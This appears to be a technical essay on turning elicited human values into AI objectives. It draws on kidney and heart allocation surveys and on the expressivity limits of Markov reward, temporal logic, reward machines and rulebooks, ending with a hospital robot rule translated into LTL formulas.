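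Three attributes with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. In the second survey, 289 people judged all 28 pairs, each time picking the patient who should get the only available kidney. They took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds a pair. Keeping all eight categories would have produced 256 possible patients and 32,640 pairs, far too many for anyone to judge. With only eight patient profiles, the researchers could also give each one its own score, without assuming that the effects of age, drinking and cancer simply add up.

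### Why the scores only break ties

The researchers estimated Bradley–Terry scores from the 8,092 choices. The scores are scaled here so that the top profile scores 1. The chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The last column shows a second set of weights the researchers tried later.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score | Evenly spaced weight |
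|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
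| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Scores of 1 and 0.236 mean that about 81% of respondents would pick the first patient over the second. As Freedman and colleagues point out, they don't mean that saving the first is four times as important, but an optimiser that adds up scores would treat them that way. The seven lower scores sum to 0.48, so the optimiser would save one patient with the top profile rather than one patient with each of the other seven profiles. No respondent expressed such a preference, because every question was about one kidney and two patients.

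For this reason the researchers let the scores decide only between matchings of equal size. They used an integer program, an optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers, here a 1 or a 0 for each cycle that goes ahead or doesn't. The program runs twice:

1. Every patient counts as 1. The program finds the largest number of transplants possible, Q.
2. The program maximises the total score of the patients who receive kidneys, on condition that at least Q patients receive one and no pair appears in two cycles.

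The condition also means that no difference between patients, however large, can outweigh one more transplant. Respondents were not asked about that either. Most of them would probably agree, and it is a far more modest assumption than treating the scores as amounts of value, but it still comes from the researchers rather than from the survey answers.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, the program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. The scores affected almost only pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, so survey respondents' views on drinking could decide whether these patients got a kidney.

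The researchers then replaced the scores with the evenly spaced weights, which keep the order but shrink every gap to 0.001, and the matchings hardly changed. This is probably because two matchings of equal size often differ by a swap of one patient for another, and then only the order matters. Ranking by the share of comparisons won gives the same order as the scores, so the Bradley–Terry model added almost nothing here. Freedman and colleagues had avoided the problem of missing magnitudes by building a target that barely needs them. They could do this because few people would dispute their main objective, the number of transplants, but the drone town has no such objective.

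A single order still leaves out disagreement among respondents. Some chose a heavy drinker over the patient at the top of the table, but the program never will when the two compete for one place. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same answers to estimate a distribution of attribute weights. Each time a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution to value the donations that the pair's donor could make. On a scale where 1 is the most preferred profile and 8 the least, the patients matched this way had a median rank of 3.24, compared with 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. The comparison favours the new method because the ranks come from the same random draws that its program maximises. The method gives minority views some influence, but it also makes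 a patient's chances depend on which weights the program draws, and no respondent had asked for that.

### Would people give the same answers again?

Freedman and colleagues asked each person about each pair once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answers when asked again. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and gave them 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The results cover the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

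Individuals repeated their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it about 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs. This rate varied widely between people. In the larger study, only 5 of 52 participants never changed their answer when a pair was repeated, while some split their answers evenly. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair).

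People wavered most when the weights fitted to their own answers gave the two patients similar totals. This complicates estimating the weights. Almost any plausible weights predict the same answers to easy questions, so the estimate depends on the close comparisons, where answers are least reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session of each person and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people about 74%. Disagreement within a person was therefore almost as high as disagreement between people, but some of it comes from fitting each model to only one session. Models fitted to the answers of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error agreed only 88% of the time. So perhaps 8 of the 20 points of disagreement within a person reflect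 people judging differently on different days.

Repeating questions can reduce this kind of error, but a one-off survey can't detect it. On one controversial pair, 53% of all answers favoured the first patient, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. A program that breaks ties by order would still always pick the first patient.

### Reasons that weights leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States while they judged pairs of kidney patients. Many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to how they decided. But when asked for the weights, they could say which features mattered more but not by how much.

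Participants often reasoned in ways that didn't fit a weighted sum. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise valued a feature nonlinearly. One treated a patient with one child and a patient with two as equal, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering either way. In a weighted sum, the second child must add as many points as the first. Two participants counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another. A more flexible function could represent both patterns if someone knew to look for them.

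Other rules don't fit any utility function. One participant looked at years of life gained first and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and three patients need a kidney:

- Ann would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Ben would gain 17 years and has one dependent.
- Cara would gain 14 years and has two dependents.

Ben beats Ann, because their years are close and he has a dependent. Cara beats Ben for the same reason. But Ann beats Cara, because a gap of six years is not close. No utility function can represent these choices, since it would have to score Cara above Ben, Ben above Ann, and Ann above Cara. The participant might well revise the rule if they saw this cycle, but a survey that presents pairs one at a time gives them no chance to notice it.

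Weights can predict every choice correctly and still leave out the reasons. Some participants took heavy drinking as a sign that a patient wouldn't look after a new kidney. Others held patients responsible for having damaged their health. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, both groups would pick the patient who rarely drank, and the heavy drinker would get the same low score. But the two reasons can lead to different decisions about a patient who has been sober for ten years, because that patient is now more likely to look after a kidney but is still responsible for the earlier damage. An engineer extending the rule to this patient can't tell from the score which reason was behind it, and so has to guess.

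Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. When they had to give their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependents should count. If someone changes an answer because they have thought of a better argument, the later answer probably deserves more weight than the earlier one, but in a repeated survey the change would look like instability.

Interviews also have weaknesses. Each participant judged only three pairs, and people may not accurately describe how they decide. Researchers can test such descriptions against larger sets of choices, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) applies models built from decision heuristics to the answers that Boerstler and colleagues collected. One heuristic in the paper's simulations gives each additional year of life less value than the one before.

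### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people about individual patients confuses means with ends. In their view, people should judge what an allocation system achieves over time, and an optimiser should determine who gets which heart.

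Their participants compared hypothetical systems by six results:

- life years gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel

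In one question, the second system had 692 fewer waiting-list deaths per year than the first, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either system or answer "too close to call".

Every choice in these questions involves numbers of patients and fairness across patients, neither of which the kidney survey could cover. Comparisons of single cases can miss that kind of fairness. But respondents can no longer express some other views. Some of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought that those who have waited longest should come first, but none of the six results records whether anyone was overtaken in the queue. The results also leave out blame for past behaviour. The six results are added content, which the researchers chose with clinical experts and from earlier work, without asking the public an open question like the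 one that began the kidney study.

The researchers assumed that each person's utility is linear. After they rescale each result to run from 0 to 1, with higher always better, utility is a weighted sum:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

They justify this with a theorem about monotone utilities, which can take any form as long as improving one result never makes the whole worse. In the worst case, the number of pairwise questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people with such utilities grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The proof uses hypothetical people who are satisfied only if a system does well enough on certain combinations of half the objectives. Knowing whether someone accepts one combination doesn't help predict whether they accept another, so finding one that both people accept can mean checking a large share of them. There are 20 such combinations for six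 objectives and 184,756 for twenty.

The theorem is a good reason not to try to learn every possible utility function, but a weaker reason to use a plain weighted sum when there are only six objectives. Many functions need only a few more parameters than a plain weighted sum. One example is a weighted sum with a threshold for deaths on the waiting list, and the interviews suggest that people do think in thresholds.

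The linear form keeps the survey short. Every answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the algorithm picks questions that shrink the remaining set quickly. The 26 participants came from academic communities, and more than half had doctorates. They needed about 40 questions each, with a range from 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. The utility function therefore reflects the preferences of people who were willing to compare tables of six statistics about 40 times.

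The average weights across participants were 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for the transplant rate, 0.10 for the rate among hard-to-match patients, 0.09 for the rate among disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 for distance. The weight for hard-to-match patients had a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than its average. This suggests that a few people cared a great deal about this criterion and most cared very little, so the average may not be close to the weight that almost any of them gave it.

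Each participant then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The fitted weights matched 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" answers. The figure rises to 91.2% if a miss counts as correct whenever the weights score the other system higher by no more than 0.1. That allowance is generous, because the two best practical policies in the study differ by only 0.011. Some misses may come from people who would have answered differently the next day, and some from the linear form of the model.

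### Did free text add anything?

Participants could also explain their choices in writing, and Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether a language model could use these explanations to predict answers better than the weighted sum does. They gave three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Mistral 7B and GPT-6 Luna) a participant's earlier choices and explanations and had them predict the ten validation answers. The best score was 73.1% correct, or 79.2% when the models also received the fitted weights and the weighted sum's prediction. The weighted sum alone scored 82.3%, which the researchers take as support for linear utility.

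This is thin support, since the test covers only 130 answers from the 13 participants who had written anything. The weighted sum got 107 right and the best language model got 103, a gap that another set of questions could easily reverse. When the language models didn't have the fitted weights to help them, the gap was 12, which is harder to dismiss, although two of the three models were small. Participants also qualified for the test by explaining a single choice, so the models may have had very little text for some of them.

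No version of the test withheld the explanations while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show whether the text helped or hurt. The validation questions also varied only the six results. If someone had written that people who wait longest should go first, the remark could not have improved any prediction, because no question covered that priority. Free text matters most for considerations the questions leave out, and a test made of the same questions can't measure that benefit.

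### What 0.95 of the optimum means

Finally, Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to optimise a policy. They computed the best possible allocation for January to March 2019 in hindsight, trained a neural network to imitate it, and simulated the resulting policy on the rest of the year. They compared it with current American practice, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and with a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

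| | Current practice | Greedy | Optimised | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
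| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Little of the increase from 0.66 to 0.95 depends on the details of people's survey answers. Life years account for about 0.12 of the 0.13 difference in utility. The greedy policy, which uses none of the elicited weights, reaches 0.92.

The ratios also depend on where the researchers set the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 0.2 to every utility would change no preference, but it would raise the utility of current practice from 0.66 to 0.76 of the optimum. The utilities therefore support a ranking of the policies, but not the claim that current practice achieves two thirds of what people want.

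The same elicited utility is used to optimise the policy and to score it, so a score of 0.95 shows that the optimisation worked well but doesn't test whether the utility's weights are right.

Comparing the policy with current practice doesn't test the weights much either. The optimised policy does better on every result except distance, so almost any weights would favour it. Comparing the optimised policy with the greedy one is a better test. The greedy policy gains 0.11 more life years per heart, while the optimised one raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 for hard-to-match patients. The fitted weights imply that participants would give up the life years for these increases, but the study doesn't report asking them to make that choice.

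## What each specification language can and cannot state

The heart researchers chose a weighted sum before asking anyone a question, so no answer could add a threshold to the result. Every specification language likewise cannot express some values. Reinforcement learning researchers have proved many of these limits, so this part of the translation depends less on survey evidence than the rest.

### Comparing languages by the orderings they produce

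A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "fly high over River Street and low over Mill Street". *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) treats an objective as an ordering of all the policies in an environment from best to worst, with ties allowed. One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can.

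Ordinary reward has almost no limits if the only requirement is that the right policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any fixed policy without randomness is optimal under some reward function. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so it also matters how the objective ranks the imperfect policies that training does find.

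Subramani and colleagues compared 17 languages. The standard one is Markov reward, in which the number for each step depends on that step alone and later steps usually get less weight. Five others can each express a task that the other four cannot:

- Limit average reward scores a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run.
- Linear temporal logic (LTL) scores it by the probability that a formula comes out true.
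- Reward machines give rewards for steps, but with a small memory of what happened earlier.
- Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term for how the agent spreads its choices, such as a bonus for acting unpredictably.
- Outer nonlinear Markov reward applies a further function, such as a pass mark, to the expected total.

Some of the 17 languages can express far more than these, and one can express everything, because a specification in it is a ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these powerful languages in general, and they conclude that none of the 17 is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They proved the expressivity results but didn't analyse how hard each language is to optimise, so their conclusion about optimisation is a judgement. Some results about the most expressive languages also rest on technicalities.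 One proof encodes an entire history as a single real number, which no computer could store exactly.

### Treating two rooms alike

Markov reward cannot express the preference that an agent make the same choice in two states, whichever choice that is. For example, an agent might pick x or y in each of two rooms, which it visits equally often whatever it picks. In the drone town, the rooms could be two streets, with x for flying high and y for flying low. The residents don't mind whether the drone flies high or low, as long as it does the same on both streets.

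Write V(xy) for the total reward of a policy that picks x in room 1 and y in room 2. Let R₁(x) be the reward for picking x in room 1, and let n be the number of visits to each room. Then:

V(xx) = nR₁(x) + nR₂(x)

V(yy) = nR₁(y) + nR₂(y)

V(xy) = nR₁(x) + nR₂(y)

V(yx) = nR₁(y) + nR₂(x)

The same four terms appear in the top two lines and in the bottom two, so

V(xx) + V(yy) = V(xy) + V(yx).

The residents want both uniform policies to rank above both mixed ones. That requires V(xx) > V(xy) and V(yy) > V(yx), but the sum of these inequalities contradicts the equation, so no choice of rewards works. Discounting later steps doesn't help, because it only replaces n with a different number for each room, and those numbers are the same for all four policies.

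Engineers could still get a drone that treats the streets alike by rewarding high flight over both. But they would be adding a preference for flying high that no resident expressed, and low flight over both streets would rank below the two unequal policies. If the drone couldn't fly high over one street, perhaps because of a crane, it would fly low there and high over the other, which is the unequal treatment the residents didn't want.

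The proof adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) in which the agent has to choose different actions in two states. The paper also mentions a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Its theorem covers tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of histories, and shows that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

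Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by a reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random and not drawn from human values, these results don't show how often a real survey would run into this limit. Fairness, though, is a common value with the kind of structure that a reward function can't express.

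### Priorities, risk and what could have happened

The heart study's weighted sum turns out to be the only way for a Markov reward to combine several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward function reproduces an ordering based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes four natural rules:

- improve the first objective, and use the second only to break ties
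- judge a policy by whichever objective it does worst on
- count how many objectives reach a set level
- maximise one objective, provided another reaches a set level

The kidney exchange used the tie-breaking rule to rank matchings first by the number of transplants and then by the patients' scores. Because the list of matchings was finite, adding the scores with a small enough weight would have had the same effect. This approach fails when policies can randomise, because two policies can then differ on the first objective by so little that a difference on the second outweighs it, however small the weight.

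Markov rewards also can't express caution about risk in general. Many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble earns 5.5 on average. Economists express such caution by giving each extra unit of gain less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable histories the same way, their totals differ only in scale and starting point, at least under the discount rates that people use in practice. A new reward function therefore can't keep the original ranking while making each extra unit worth less. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, but the reward for the current step doesn't take that into account. A translator who knows the environment in detail can sometimes write a reward function that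 produces the cautious behaviour there, but it would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

Other values concern what could happen rather than what does. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires that return remain possible, not that the agent return. For one known environment, a translator can list every state from which return is possible and write a reward function from the list, but no single reward function works in all environments. LTL has the same limitation, since its formulas describe only what occurs. A town that wants its drones always to be able to reach a safe landing place would need a different logic, such as computation tree logic, or a new list of states whenever a building goes up.

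### When every violation is equally false

An LTL formula is either true or false of a history, so it can't rank violations by how bad they are or rank permitted flights against each other. Subramani and colleagues point out that if the environment and policies are deterministic, each policy produces one history and gets one of only two values, so an LTL formula can't strictly rank three policies.

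Scoring a policy by the probability that the formula is true restores some gradation. A drone that breaks the noise limit on 1% of days ranks above one that breaks it on 2%. But the score ignores how bad each violation is, so the drone with fewer breaches ranks higher even if its breaches are far louder.

The translator also has to add a time span. Suppose a drone strays past the school on one flight in a million. The probability that it *never* does so is 99% over 10,000 flights but zero over an endless run, the same as for a drone that passes the school on every flight. Discounted rewards, by contrast, cannot sharply separate "never" from "almost never" because, as Subramani and colleagues point out, a small change in a policy changes its discounted score only slightly, even with a reward machine.

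Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to continuous time and measured quantities. It offers a robustness score, which is the margin by which a history satisfies or violates a formula. For "always at or below 50 decibels", the score is 50 minus the loudest reading. The table compares this score with two ways engineers have measured speed-limit violations by self-driving cars.

| Flight | Formula | Robustness | Minutes above 50 | Minutes × largest excess |
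|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 decibels throughout | true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 decibels for 1 minute | false | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 decibels for 10 minutes | false | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 decibels for 1 minute | false | −40 | 1 | 40 |

All three scores match the formula on which flights comply, but they rank the violations differently, and nobody in the town has said which ranking they mean. Robustness leaves out duration, the count of minutes leaves out loudness, and the product treats ten minutes at one decibel over the limit as equal to one minute at ten decibels over.

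Combining conditions also requires choosing units. The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, so a drone at 54 decibels, 190 metres from the school, scores −10 because it is 10 metres too close. If the engineers measure distance in kilometres, that margin becomes −0.01, and the drone scores −4 because it is 4 decibels too loud. Subramani and colleagues leave STL out of their comparison because it is equivalent to LTL in discrete time. The equivalence holds for STL's true-or-false verdicts, but its robustness scores belong with another of the 17 languages they compare, functions that assign a number to each history.

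### Memory, thresholds and ranked rules

Reward machines solve the two-room problem. A reward machine has a finite number of states and moves between them as events occur, and the reward depends on these moves. If the agent alternates between the rooms, the machine only needs to store the last choice and give 1 point whenever the next choice matches it. Both uniform policies then earn a point on every visit after the first, and both mixed policies earn nothing.

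The translator has to decide what the machine stores. In this machine, "alike" means "the same as last time". If an emergency forces the drone to fly low over Mill Street once, the machine gives it no reason to even out the number of low flights later. If residents want every street to have the same number of low flights over the year, they need a machine that counts, and a finite machine can count only up to a fixed limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes extensions that add numbers, a stack or other memory.

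Reward machines weaken the supposed trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation. When the agent also observes the machine's state, the reward depends only on the current step, so standard learning algorithms apply, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explains. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a similar construction for a class of objectives that includes every LTL formula. It encodes these objectives in nondeterministic reward machines, which reduces the task to one ordinary algorithms can handle.

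*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, while Subramani and colleagues find that each can express tasks the other can't. These claims are compatible because they use different measures of expressiveness. The thesis compares which sets of histories each language can single out, and reward machines can't state conditions on infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues compare which orderings of policies each can express, where graded rewards give reward machines an advantage. Orderings are the better test for elicited values, because people usually have views about better and worse as well as about what is allowed.

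Outer nonlinear Markov reward can express "make this happen with at least 50% probability, and anything above that is no better". No function that scores individual histories can express this, because rewarding the event at all makes a higher probability better. Such a threshold may suit people who mean "good enough" literally, but the translator must still add one number, the 50%.

Ranked rules use priorities instead of exchange rates. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and a rulebook ranks some rules above others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The engineers pay particular attention to cases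 where a car has to break a rule. For collisions with people, the rule measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will slow down as much as possible.

A rulebook ranks its rules, so it doesn't need to specify how many crossed lane lines are as bad as one collision. But because the ranking is strict, if quiet ranks above speed, a noise reduction of a tenth of a decibel justifies any delay, unless the rule for quiet has a tolerance for small differences. Rules of equal rank may still need weights.

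Changing a single priority can change which vehicle a car hits. In one test, a simulated car travelling at 9.5 metres per second finds two vehicles about 12 metres ahead and can't avoid hitting one. If all collisions count alike, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that informed public debate, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability. Their working rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

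Rulebooks can also leave outcomes unranked. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle closely within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more space. If the rulebook ranks neither lane-keeping nor clearance above the other, neither path counts as better. The planner has to choose a path, so developers add priorities until the order is complete.

None of the 17 languages that Subramani and colleagues compare can leave two policies unranked. Their paper defines an objective as a total preorder, an ordering in which any two policies are either ranked or tied. The most expressive language can express every objective only because this definition excludes incomplete preferences. The comparison omits sets of utility functions, which leave two policies unranked when the functions disagree about their order.

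### The case for a single reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this holds. It assumes that goals are preferences over histories, or over lotteries between histories, and shows that a Markov reward exists for these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

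The new axiom concerns what happens when the same step comes before two possible continuations. How much better one continuation is than the other may shrink by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. The order of the continuations can't reverse. If a goal meets all five axioms, the utility of a history breaks down step by step:

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

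Here r is the reward. This version is slightly more general than the standard one, because the discount can vary from step to step. Elicited values can break each of the five axioms:

| Axiom | A value that breaks it | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Sartre's student ranks neither his mother nor the war effort first | Keep several utility functions |
| Transitivity | A kidney interviewee counts dependents only when the years of life gained are close | Show the person the cycle and ask again |
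| Independence | "Expected noise must be at most 50 decibels" | Score each year's actual average instead |
| Continuity | "No saving of time justifies any risk to a child" | Use ranked rules, or agree on a price |
| Temporal γ-indifference | "Treat both rooms alike" | Add memory |

The noise limit breaks independence. The river route has 50 decibels and takes 14 minutes, while the high street has 54 and takes 7. Only the river route meets the limit, so it is better. If each is mixed half and half with a detour over the fields, at 40 decibels and 20 minutes, the averages are 45 decibels and 17 minutes with the river, and 47 decibels and 13.5 minutes with the high street. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the faster one, with the high street, is better. Mixing in the same third option has reversed the order, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a small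 abstract example.

The two-room value breaks the new axiom because choosing x in the second room is better after x in the first but worse after y. The defence of scalar reward is strongest here, because the four older axioms already guarantee a numerical reward, which is the rise in utility when a step is added to the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that came before, so the obstacle is a lack of memory, and designers can add memory. Bowling and colleagues discuss a standard example of risk aversion that also breaks the new axiom, and adding information to the state fixes the problem.

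Another objection is that people are irrational, since psychologists have found that human choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the hypothesis concerns goals, and people can pursue a coherent goal badly. This is a good reply when someone answers carelessly or would correct a cycle after seeing it. It doesn't help with completeness, because a person can think clearly and still rank neither option above the other. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention justice and mercy as virtues that may be incomparable.

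Subramani and colleagues question whether more expressive languages are worth much if reasonable preferences should satisfy the independence and continuity axioms. When only finitely many histories are possible, and people judge policies only by the lotteries over histories they produce, any complete ordering that no score on histories can express must violate at least one of these axioms. Their doubt seems fair for orderings that violate continuity. A resident who says that no saving of time justifies any risk to a child probably still accepts delivery vans on the road, so giving risk a large but finite weight may be closer to her view than giving safety absolute priority. But that weight is an addition to what she said until she agrees to it.

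Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies with the same histories are equally good, so their argument does not cover some values. For example, a resident may want a drone that *would* give way to an air ambulance, even if none ever comes, and a preference over actual histories cannot express this.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for objectives with strict priorities. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses goals such as keeping a total within a given range, and observes that the history of reward has had more to do with computational convenience than with expressive power.

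### Learning such values from people's answers

Most methods that learn a reward from human data assume a Markov reward, and in the two-room case this assumption can lose a unanimous preference. Suppose every resident prefers each uniform policy to each mixed one, and engineers fit a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each choice in each room. For every answer that favours x in a room, another favours y there. The best fit therefore gives x and y equal rewards, so all four policies get the same score, as if the residents were indifferent.

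Language models can run into the same problem. A reward model that scores each response separately can't express "answer this question for both kinds of user or for neither", because that rule depends on the responses to two prompts together, and the prompts correspond to the two rooms. Fitting the same comparisons more closely wouldn't change that.

One remedy is to ask people about whole histories. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that learns from a score given at the end of each episode. Such a score can reflect how the parts of the episode fit together, so a resident could give a low score to a week in which one street got all the noise. The designer still has to choose an episode long enough to show the imbalance.

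Other researchers infer the memory from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) recovers a machine from optimal behaviour without seeing its rewards or internal states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without labels for the events that matter, and their method can query how a history continues when more data is needed. They demonstrate it on small grid worlds. These methods are promising for learning from a skilled demonstrator, but the residents of the drone town have never flown a drone, so they can't demonstrate optimal behaviour, and a survey doesn't supply it.

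*RLAF* (2025) trains agents on comparisons of histories for tasks that need memory, and reports that this method often outperforms reward machines. The comparisons come from an automaton rather than people, and somebody has to write that automaton first. The method therefore helps an agent learn a finished specification but does not address how to get one from people.

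## From a sentence to a temporal-logic formula

Suppose a hospital asks its staff how a delivery robot should behave in an emergency, and a nurse answers, "After an alarm the robot stays out of the room until a nurse arrives." A colleague would know what she meant, but an engineer translating her rule into linear temporal logic (LTL) would have to ask her several more questions or guess the answers.

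### What the nurse left open

- Which alarms count? The patient's call button, the fire alarm and the robot's own battery warning are all alarms.
- What counts as a nurse arriving? The robot probably knows only that someone held a nurse's badge to a reader, which misses a nurse who runs in behind a doctor.
- What counts as being in the room? A robot parked in the doorway may be outside according to its map and still block the bed.
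- What if the robot is already inside? "Stays out" assumes that it isn't.
- Does the rule apply at the moment of the alarm, or only just after it?
- What if the alarm keeps ringing after the nurse has come?
- Does a nurse have to come at all?

The first three questions are about proxies, and a poor proxy can spoil a perfect formula. The others are about time, which the logic can express precisely once somebody has decided. Let "alarm", "nurse" and "inside" stand for statements that are true or false at each step. Two obvious formulas are:

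Strong until: G(alarm → (¬inside U nurse))

Weak until: G(alarm → (¬inside W nurse))

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Under both formulas, the robot has to be outside at the step when the alarm sounds and at every later step, up to but not including the one when a nurse arrives. The strong until, U, also requires that a nurse eventually arrives. The weak until, W, doesn't: p W q is true if p holds forever or if p U q is true. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page of standard formulas, has templates for the weak reading and for a third one, in which the rule applies only if a nurse does come later:

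Conditional: G((alarm ∧ ¬nurse ∧ F nurse) → (¬inside U nurse))

Here ∧ means "and" and F means "eventually". The three formulas disagree about histories in which no nurse comes.

| History, with an alarm at step 1 | Strong until | Weak until | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays out, nurse arrives at step 4 | true | true | true |
| Robot stays out forever, no nurse ever comes | false | true | true |
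| Robot goes in at step 3, no nurse ever comes | false | false | true |
| Robot goes in at step 3, nurse arrives at step 4 | false | false | false |

In the second history the robot does all it can, yet the strong until is false because the staff failed to come. A robot trained to make that formula true would also have a reason to find a nurse, which may be a good idea but isn't part of the instruction it was given. If nobody comes, the weak until keeps the robot out forever, even if it is carrying the drug the patient needs. Under the conditional formula, whether the robot broke the rule at step 3 depends on whether somebody comes at step 4. The nurse who gave the instruction didn't choose between these readings, probably because she assumed someone would come.

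Sometimes a rule's purpose shows which reading is meant. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) cites a European railway requirement with the same structure. After an emergency brake command, the brakes must stay on until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the event. The conditional reading would allow the brakes to release if the driver never responds, which the rule's writers cannot have intended.

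When the purpose doesn't settle which formula is right, the engineers can still narrow down what they need to ask. Every history that satisfies the strong until also satisfies the weak until, and every history that satisfies the weak until also satisfies the conditional formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) uses such relations to search a pool of candidates written by a language model for the strongest and weakest conditions that bracket the sentence, instead of picking one translation. With the three formulas above, the engineers would know that under every reading the first history is fine and the last is a violation, so they would ask the nurse only about the two in between.

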